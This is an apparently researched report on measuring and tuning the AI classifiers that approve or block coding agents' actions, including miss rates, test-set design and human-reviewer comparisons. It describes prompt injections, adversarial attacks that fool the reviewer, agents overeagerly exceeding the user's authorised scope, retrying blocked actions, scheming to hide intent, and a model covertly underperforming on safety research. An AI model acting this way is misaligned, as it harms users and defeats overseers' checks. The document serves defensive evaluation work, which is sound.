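Standing rules are a likely source of such gaps. A user tired of approving Python scripts might permit every command that begins with "python", even though a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had permitted all shell commands, and another 43% had rules about as broad as the Python one. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where one settings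 file always permitted a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

Codex sorts actions by what they can reach. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

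| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted the user, whereas with manual approval all of them would have. The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead.

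OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, recommends adjusting the sandbox or adding narrow rules when too many routine requests reach the reviewer, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. OpenAI (2026) does this internally, with rules that permit certain commands that only display information and network settings that allow some web domains, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Fixed rules suit these simple cases better than a language model because anyone can read them and they give the same answer every time.

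### What information the detector receives

Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the proposed actions but removes the assistant's explanations, because the classifier might accept a false one. For example, an assistant about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, or that the branch was definitely its own.

Anthropic also removes command output and the contents of files and web pages from the classifier's input, because these may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted to take over the assistant. Suppose a planted instruction leads the assistant to send passwords to an unknown address. The classifier never receives the instruction, so the attacker can't use it to influence the verdict. The classifier can still block the transfer, because the user never asked for one. A separate check scans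 incoming material before the assistant reads it and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

Without explanations and outputs, the classifier sometimes lacks evidence it needs. If the assistant tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the assistant found the ID in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic included explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an assistant goes further than the user wanted. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

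According to OpenAI, Auto-review receives command outputs and the messages Codex has shown the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more evidence about what an action would affect, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker or Codex may have written.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra information helps. They recorded actions that three coding assistants proposed during tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Nine language models then judged the same 227 actions, 143 of which fell outside what the user was supposed to have authorised. The table gives the share of those 143 that the models wrongly approved, pooled over all nine.

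| Information given to the model | Original request | Request with the permitted scope added |
|---|---|---|
| Request and proposed actions | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus command outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current details of each target | 59% | 1% |

Extra evidence didn't reduce misses until the models were also given the rules. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor any output contained the rule that made the action wrong, such as "delete only your own files". Without that rule, evidence that a file belonged to a colleague didn't show that deleting it was wrong. Adding one statement of the permitted scope also lowered false alarms from 25% to 9%.

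These gains are probably larger than most organisations would see. The benchmark uses deliberately vague requests, and the added statements came from its answer key, so they were always complete and correct. But the result suggests that a detector needs a written definition of an error as much as human labellers do.

Some facts can reach the classifier without passing through text that the assistant or an attacker controls. Claude Code now runs its own check for unsaved work in a code repository before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also has the classifier check whether a repository is public before the assistant sends code to it.

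When the assistant hands part of a task to a second agent, the assistant's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in that instruction appears to have the user's approval. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case a prompt injection took over the agent partway through.

### One stage or two

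A detector that reasons at length about every action makes fewer false alarms than a quick one, but it is slow and expensive. Auto mode uses two stages to avoid most of that delay and expense. The fast stage gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Any action it passes runs at once. If it flags an action, the reasoning stage works through the same material step by step and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

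Anthropic measured both arrangements on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the reasoning stage can remove flags but never add them. Adding this stage can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast stage had flagged, which cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had caught, which lowered recall from 93.4% to 83%.

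In the earlier example of a million actions, the fast stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions and block about 85,000 harmless ones. With the reasoning stage added, the detector catches 83 and blocks about 4,000. The reasoning stage therefore prevents roughly 81,000 false alarms but lets through ten more dangerous actions, or about 8,000 fewer false alarms per extra miss. This is worthwhile only if a missed action does less harm than 8,000 unnecessary blocks. The ratio is rough because it depends on a miss rate measured on only 52 cases.

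In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague approval as permission for the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An organisation that worries more about misses than interruptions could block an action when either stage flags it. The miss rate would be no higher than with the fast stage alone, but the false alarm rate would be at least 8.5%, and the reasoning stage would have to examine every action the fast stage passed.

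Auto-review has a single reviewer, which at launch was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model with a low reasoning setting. It can reason about every request because most actions stay inside the sandbox and never go to review. Unlike auto mode's fast stage, which selects actions for review by how suspicious they look, the sandbox selects them by whether they reach outside it, so a strange action inside the sandbox gets no review.

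Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. On synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, it caught 90.2% of prompt injections, although the team often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review also caught 96.1% of runs in the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, where a run counts as caught if any of its actions is rejected.

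The 99.1% approval rate doesn't imply that 0.9% of good requests triggered false alarms, because users may have approved some requests that deserved refusal. Auto-review's 90.3% recall isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because one figure comes from synthetic cases and the other from real ones. Measuring recall over whole runs instead of individual actions also raises it. If a run contained five bad actions and a reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would reject at least one of them in 97% of runs.

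### Where to set the threshold

Whether to block a doubtful decision depends on how likely it is to be bad and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a decision is bad with probability p, that letting a bad one through costs L, and that a false alarm costs c. Blocking is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives the threshold

p > c / (c + L)

Take a bad decision that would cost €500. The costs of a false alarm below are invented, but the spread between them is realistic.

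| What follows a false alarm | Cost of the false alarm | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The software retries | €0.02 | 0.004% |
| An analyst spends five minutes on the case | €4 | 0.8% |
| The firm refuses a good customer | €40 | 7.4% |

The same detector should therefore block at a much lower score when the software can try again than when a customer gets a refusal. The calculation assumes that a block always prevents the loss. If analysts sometimes approve bad cases, or a retry gets the bad action through in another form, blocking prevents less loss and the threshold should be higher.

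The harm a false alarm does in a queue also depends on how many other false alarms there are. If an analyst has spare time, a false alarm wastes five minutes. Once the queue is full, as in the Pix simulation, each additional false alarm can displace a real one. An organisation therefore has to choose the threshold and the number of analysts together.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) shows that the better detector can depend on the consequences of its errors. It compared two models that decide which permissions an AI agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, against 11% for Claude Haiku. If the system only records what it would have withheld, these errors don't interrupt any work, and the study favors RoBERTa-large for its precision.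 If the system enforces the model's decisions, the affected tasks fail, and Claude Haiku may be the better choice even though it grants unnecessary permissions.

When a person has to read each alarm, the time spent checking enters the calculation even if the alarm is correct. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use this formula for a model that comments on possible bugs in proposed code:

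value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a wrong comment wastes ten more, a comment is worth posting when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision because developers stop using a noisy tool. It makes the opposite choice for automated checks used in training code-writing models, where over-sensitivity is acceptable. Auto mode's fast stage can also be over-sensitive, because its false alarms mostly just lead to a second check by a model.

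A language model that answers only yes or no produces no score to adjust, so its designers set the threshold partly through the wording of its instructions. Auto-review's instructions have it weigh how much harm an action could do against how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI says Auto-review can approve a high-risk action if the authorisation is strong enough.

This leaves open what to do with a minor action that nobody authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on 84 out-of-scope actions after adding the permitted scope to each request. It rated 76 as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, and its stated reason was nearly always that the effects were small or reversible. Those 16 are misses if an error means exceeding the user's permission, but perhaps not if it means causing serious harm.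 An organisation has to decide which definition it is using before it can tell whether the threshold is wrong.

For some harms, a strict rule is safer than a threshold. Anthropic now includes sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions its classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who intends to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule still depends on the classifier recognising that an action would send code or secrets to outsiders.

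### What happens after a block

In both products, the assistant receives a reason for each block and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. This makes false alarms cheap, but it also gives a dangerous action more chances. If a detector misses 17% of dangerous actions and an assistant tries three variants of one, the chance that at least one gets through is

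1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%,

assuming that the detector's mistakes on the variants are independent. The chance would be lower if the detector recognised all three in the same way, and higher if the assistant learned from each refusal.

Claude Code limits such repeated attempts by asking the user to decide after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Codex stops working on the user's latest request after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews.

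Claude Code limits the total number of blocks, so false alarms add up in long sessions. With false alarms on 0.4% of actions, it would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. With the fast stage alone, it would reach that limit after about 235, so users would soon be answering prompts again. Codex limits the recent rate of denials, so a long session doesn't use up its limit. But an assistant denied once in every ten reviews would never reach Codex's limit, while Claude Code would stop it at the twentieth block.

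False alarms also tend to cluster. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about an organisation's own systems. Three blocks in a row may therefore indicate a missing setting more often than a dangerous assistant.

A system can fall back on a person only if one is available. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs that reached either limit. By November it had changed this so that the blocked action still doesn't run but the assistant keeps working, unless the organisation has set up another way to answer permission requests. Anyone who relies on the limit to stop an unattended assistant should check what their version does.

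Designers also have to decide what happens when the detector gives no answer. Claude Code blocks the action, whereas on Pix a transfer settles if its holding period runs out. Blocking is safer, but it can make a broken detector look good. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the new model refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

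Users can overrule some blocks, but both companies keep these approvals narrow. In Codex, an approval covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. In Claude Code, an approval normally covers one action, and the user has to name the branch to permit a forced overwrite. Telling the assistant "you can force-push" isn't enough. This rule addresses the misses in which the classifier interpreted a vague approval too broadly.

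### What the makers don't promise

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI warns that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". In adversarial testing by people and software, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands the user had not authorized. They are fixing such cases but don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

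They also exclude protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. They recommend other monitoring for scheming, including of the model's reasoning. Monitoring can also fail. *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had revised a review check after two internal coding tasks exposed ways to disrupt it.

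Anthropic judges the 17% miss rate against what the user would otherwise do. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who would have turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who would have examined every action carefully.

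## Testing the detector before relying on it

Testers need good decisions to measure a detector's false alarm rate and bad decisions to measure its miss rate. Good decisions are easy to find, but bad ones are so rare that testers usually have to collect, invent or plant them. Their choice of method can change the measured miss rate severalfold.

### Where the test cases come from

A random sample of real traffic is the best source of good decisions for measuring false alarms. With the 10,000 ordinary actions in its test, for example, Anthropic could estimate auto mode's false-alarm rate at between about 0.3% and 0.5% with 95% confidence. The same sample is nearly useless for measuring misses, because if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, it contains only about one dangerous action. OpenAI measured Auto-review's recall partly on synthetic cases because it found that its internal traffic "undersamples"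 dangerous situations.

An incident log contains real bad decisions, but only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of automated code review, which contain only bugs that people had already found. Suppose an assistant takes 100 bad actions and people notice the 50 most obvious. If a detector catches 45 of the noticed actions but only 20 of the other 50, a test on the incident log shows 90% recall when the true figure is 65%.

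An incident log also can't contain failures that haven't happened yet. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways existing tests hadn't covered, then turning those failures into new tests. In November 2026, the company reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

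Synthetic cases can cover harms that nobody has seen, in whatever number the testers want. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic cases of data leaks, for example, included many that were disguised. But a generated set contains only the tricks its makers thought of, and a low miss rate on data leaks is no evidence that the detector will catch deleted branches.

Seeded cases are known bad cases that testers plant in the normal stream of work. For example, in Anthropic's study of paid testers, a research vendor replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Seeding also tests the whole route a decision takes. OpenAI's Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox, so planting a harmless imitation of a harmful action there can reveal a gap that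 a test handing cases straight to Auto-review would miss.

The strictest test uses adversarial cases that the detector's developer never sees. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mostly by giving the classifier more facts about the code repository and clearer rules on handling data. Apollo tested the new version on a second set it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

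This suggests that the changes did more than fix weaknesses to particular attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic gives these figures only for the two sets combined, so they include attacks it had seen. If the old version also missed 12% of the hidden set, the new one would miss about 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8% of it. Anthropic also warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic.

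### How the miss rate changes with the cases

A miss rate is an average over the bad cases in a test, so it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a detector misses 5% of blatant violations and 60% of ambiguous ones. Its miss rate is 10.5% if a tenth of the violations in the test are ambiguous and 54.5% if nine tenths are.

Published results for coding assistants vary even more than this. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 ambiguous requests for testing auto mode. The requests are to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They differ in how clearly they state the task, how many targets they cover and whether they concern a high-risk environment. An answer key lists which targets the assistant may touch. Yang and colleagues later ran the same requests through Claude Code, Codex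 and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Product and date | Bad cases | How testers labelled them | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | Employees' refusals and later flags | 17% (about 9 of 52) |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | Bad by construction | 5.7% (57 of 1,000) |
| Claude Code, mid-2026, before hardening | Apollo's attacks | Bad by construction | 12% |
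| Claude Code, mid-2026, after hardening | Apollo's attacks | Bad by construction | 7% |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | AmPermBench, all actions | Claude Opus with the answer key | 81% (115 of 142) |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | AmPermBench, checked actions only | Claude Opus with the answer key | 70% (64 of 91) |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | AmPermBench, checked actions only | Program with the answer key | 54% (13 of 24) |
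| Qwen Code, November 2026 | AmPermBench, checked actions only | Program with the answer key | 80% (28 of 35) |
| Codex, November 2026 | AmPermBench, checked actions only | Program with the answer key | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Codex, at Auto-review's launch | OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions | Bad by construction | 9.7% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because the 52 real cases were accidents in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. This placement also helps explain why auto mode did so much better against Apollo's attacks, which were far more malicious. Sending passwords to a stranger looks harmful from the command alone, but a command that cancels a colleague's job looks exactly like one that cancels the user's own.

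The 81% also includes actions that the classifier never checked. In Ji and colleagues' simulated environment, the usual command for cancelling a job was sometimes unavailable, so the assistant edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Auto mode doesn't check such edits, and 51 of the 142 out-of-scope actions got through this way. Most companies don't keep their job queue in an editable project file, but many define servers and networks in such files. The 81% figure is more relevant to them, though 70% better reflects the classifier's judgement. Even within this benchmark, the miss rate ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files.

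The versions tested also differ. Between April and November, Anthropic replaced both the model that does the work and the one that checks it. The newer assistant proposed 24 out-of-scope actions that reached the classifier, compared with 91 in April. The drop from 70% to 54% may reflect a better classifier, a different set of actions or both. Codex's two figures come from different reviewing models. Yang and colleagues had also set Codex to request approval for commands that it would normally run in its sandbox without review. A change of model seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 9.7% and 93%. OpenAI had written that its results on dangerous actions gave the company "enough confidence to deploy it internally".

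False-alarm rates vary in the same way. Claude Code's rate was 0.4% on the work of Anthropic's employees. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it was about 12% on permitted actions in banking and messaging tasks with planted malicious instructions, and 37% on the ambiguous requests.

A different benchmark can suggest the opposite problem. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave language models written workplace scenarios, each with the evidence needed to decide whether an action should go ahead. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the bad actions but wrongly held up 28.1% of the good ones. Someone who had read only this study might loosen a detector that Ji and colleagues' results would suggest tightening.

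### Weak detectors and missing rules

On the ambiguous requests, the three products barely distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. Claude Code blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones. The other two blocked permitted actions more often than forbidden ones, at 10% versus 7% for Codex and 31% versus 20% for Qwen Code. None of these differences was statistically significant.

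However, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke unstated rules, and AmPermBench's wording shows how this happens. Some requests are to cancel "my" stale jobs in a range of tickets, and others leave out "my". In both cases, the answer key permits cancelling only the user's own jobs. Ji and colleagues call this key "not subjective", which is fair in that a program can apply it. But the requests without "my" give a detector no indication that the rule exists.

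When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, each product's own checker made far fewer errors on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

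A stricter threshold would have reduced misses but increased false alarms. Stating the rules reduced both, which is strong evidence that missing information caused most of the original errors.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents in company systems. Each of its 142 tasks pairs two situations with different correct answers, and in 140 tasks the initial text is identical for both. A detector that reads only that text and always gives the same answer to the same input can therefore be right about both situations in at most two tasks, or 1.4%. Even a better model would need to look up who has permission to do what to exceed this limit.

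One could still argue that the detectors were at fault. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat whatever the assistant chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked actions whose scope was unclear, even without knowing the hidden rule. But it would then also have blocked many permitted actions, because the requests behind them were equally vague. Asking the user would often have been the best response, but in these tests a question counts as a block.

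Yang and colleagues found 26 misses that remained after the rules were explicit, and these are easier to attribute. In six, the checker lacked information that appeared only in command output, such as the owner of a job that the command identified by number. In seven, it approved the action because the risk seemed low or the effect reversible. Three involved commands that changed nothing. Nobody could determine the cause of the other ten because Codex's full reasons had not been saved.

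Stating the rules also changed the actions the assistants proposed. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. These runs can't measure a miss rate because they contained no out-of-scope actions to detect, but they suggest that writing down permissions may prevent more harm than improving the detector.

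An organisation whose staff write vague requests should therefore plan around the higher miss rates. The lower rates are more relevant if it keeps accurate written permissions and gives them to both the assistant and the detector. It should find out how vague its requests are before choosing which rates to use. When users named the exact target, the three assistants proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of requests, compared with 31% to 75% for the vaguest requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar tendency in a larger benchmark, where assistants crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, mostly by guessing what an unclear request meant.

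### How much a small test can establish

Nine misses in 52 cases is a miss rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. If the true miss rate were 30%, a detector would have about a 2.5% chance of missing nine or fewer, and if it were 8%, a similar chance of missing nine or more. For Claude Code's 13 misses in 24 cases, the interval is about 33% to 74%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the tests. But neither test is precise enough to show whether a modest change to the detector helped.

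These intervals assume the cases are independent, but several actions can come from one request, and one error in interpreting the request can make the detector wrong about all of them. Ji and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, which gave an interval of 74% to 87% around their 81%.

Detectors built on language models can also give different answers to the same case. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the 24 actions in the original run, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them twice. Anthropic's figures may be averages over repeated runs, because the 6.6% miss rate for its fast stage doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses in 52 cases. Repeating a test reduces the noise from inconsistent answers but adds no new cases, so the interval for 52 cases should stay about as wide.

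The difference between cases and repeats matters most when a test finds no failures. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios that the evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran ten times each. With 720 independent scenarios, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4% at 95% confidence. With 72, it is about 4%, because even if attacks succeeded 4% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05) that none of the 72 succeeded.

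The result is also weak evidence about the detector. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

An organisation can calculate in advance how many bad cases it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 10%, it needs 29 independent cases with no misses, 46 with one miss, 61 with two or 103 with five. The 29-case test needs the fewest cases, but a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass it only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹).

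### Tuning on the test set

A test stops being a fair measure once developers use its results to choose between designs. Suppose they try 20 wordings of a detector's instructions on the same 52 bad cases, and every wording has a true miss rate of 17%. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will miss about four cases on average, or 8%. The team would seem to have halved the miss rate, but the chosen wording would still miss 17% of new cases. In practice, different wordings tend to miss many of the same cases, so the effect is usually smaller.

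Anthropic tuned auto mode's fast stage on its set of real overeager actions and used the same set to compare designs. The published miss rates may therefore be somewhat lower than the rates for new actions of the same kind. Anthropic had good reason to reuse these cases, since real ones are scarce, but the reuse makes Apollo's hidden set more valuable.

Publication causes a similar problem, because later models may train on the cases or on news about them. Serdar and Mertayak based some of their scenarios on well-known incidents, such as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent out unlawful debt notices. Models judged 98.5% of these correctly, but only 63.8% of similar-looking scenarios in which the evidence showed that the action was authorised. Disputed labels may explain much of this gap, which shrank from about 35 points to about 4 when the researchers used the majority labels of three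 other raters. The models could also have recognised a famous story and ignored the evidence. The researchers plan to move rankings to new, sealed sets of cases as the public ones become contaminated.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited detectors that label the behaviour of AI agents. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers, and one detector reported whether an agent had checked a result. A human reviewer agreed with this detector in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but the counts behind that figure look much worse.

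| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not checked | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Four of the detector's 16 reports of a check were correct, a precision of 25%. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 cases, or 93%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.29. The detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

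Because the reviewer could see the detector's labels, Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label 40 random cases without those labels. The two people's kappa with each other was also 0.29, so the human labels were too inconsistent to serve as a reliable reference. The first remedy is to define "checked" more clearly, because adding test cases would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

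In the same audit, the team tuned another detector, which traced whether wrong results affected later work, after reviewing its mistakes. On the reviewed cases, the revised version agreed with the reviewer about recovery from a wrong result 19 times out of 19. It agreed with the two independent labellers 17 times out of 20 and 17 out of 18. The samples are small and the review procedures differed, but the perfect score was clearly too high.

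Claude Opus 5.5's refusals showed that detectors can also block bad actions by accident. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with sets of cases in which the action stays the same and only the permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. A detector that blocks everything gets half of these cases wrong.

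In one test, a small model let through none of 80 forbidden actions, but it correctly refused only 22. The system blocked the other 58 by default because the model's answers didn't follow the required format. The model also let through only 10 of 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced it to use the right format, it still let through no forbidden actions, and it let through 71 of the permitted ones. The miss rate was zero both times, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the improvement.

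### A test that would justify reliance

The following procedure would give an organisation reasonable grounds to rely on a detector for a particular class of decisions.

1. Before testing, write down what counts as an error and the highest miss and false-alarm rates that would be acceptable. Record the exact version of the detector, including its model, instructions and settings.
2. Measure false alarms on a random sample of the organisation's own traffic. Have people label every decision that the detector flags and a random share of those it passes.
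3. Collect bad cases from incidents, and write others for serious harms that haven't occurred. Include pairs in which only the permission differs, and report the results for each source separately.
4. Have someone outside the development team build a hidden set of adversarial cases. Once the developers have used its results to change the detector, replace it with a new set.
5. Test requests as staff actually write them, then repeat the test with the permission rules stated. A large improvement means that the organisation should fix its rules before it replaces the detector.
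6. Run each case several times, but count cases, not runs, when calculating the interval. Save the detector's reasons, and count refusals to answer, time-outs and unreadable answers separately from correct blocks.
7. Plant harmless imitations of bad decisions in the live system while people still approve every decision. Count any that bypass the detector as misses.
8. Rely on the detector only for classes of decision in which the upper bounds on both error rates, not just the measured rates, are within the limits. Repeat the test when the detector, the software it checks or the kind of work changes.

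## Comparing the system with the human reviewers it would replace

A detector that misses 17% of dangerous actions is worse than a reviewer who misses 5% and much better than one who misses 80%. Whether removing review makes decisions less safe therefore depends on how many bad decisions the current reviewers catch under normal working conditions.

Sometimes the alternative to a detector is no review. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off permission prompts for a shell command.

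Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people review. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many approve by reflex. But if one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. Measuring how well people review requires cases with known correct answers.

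### Ways to measure a reviewer

Seeded cases give a reviewer's recall directly. The organisation should also count false alarms on ordinary cases, as it would for a detector.

Blind double review estimates reviewers' recall from real cases, which two people judge separately. Suppose the first finds 30 bad decisions, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a recall of 75%. The total number of bad decisions is then about 30 / 0.75 = 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four remain undetected. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If some bad decisions are hard for everyone to spot, the true recall is lower and more than four remain undetected.

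A detector can replace one of two reviewers if the remaining reviewer doesn't see its verdict first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used this arrangement. Radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a case to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 39 months of follow-up to compare Google's AI with the original first readers of 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The readers caught 43.7% of the cancers and the AI caught 54.1%, but the AI also raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Both detection rates look low partly because the follow-up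 counted cancers that may not have been visible on the original mammograms. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough that its threshold needed resetting, so even a comparison with real readers may not predict how a system will perform in live use.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professionals as testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Each tester met one seeded dangerous command partway through a session, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

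| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Where they disagreed, the classifier caught 800 commands and the testers caught 6, a split that chance can't explain. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Blocking every command flagged by either the tester or the classifier would have stopped 943 instead of 937, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

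Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue or habit is a likely reason for the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Showing each tester several planted dangerous commands at random points would separate these explanations.

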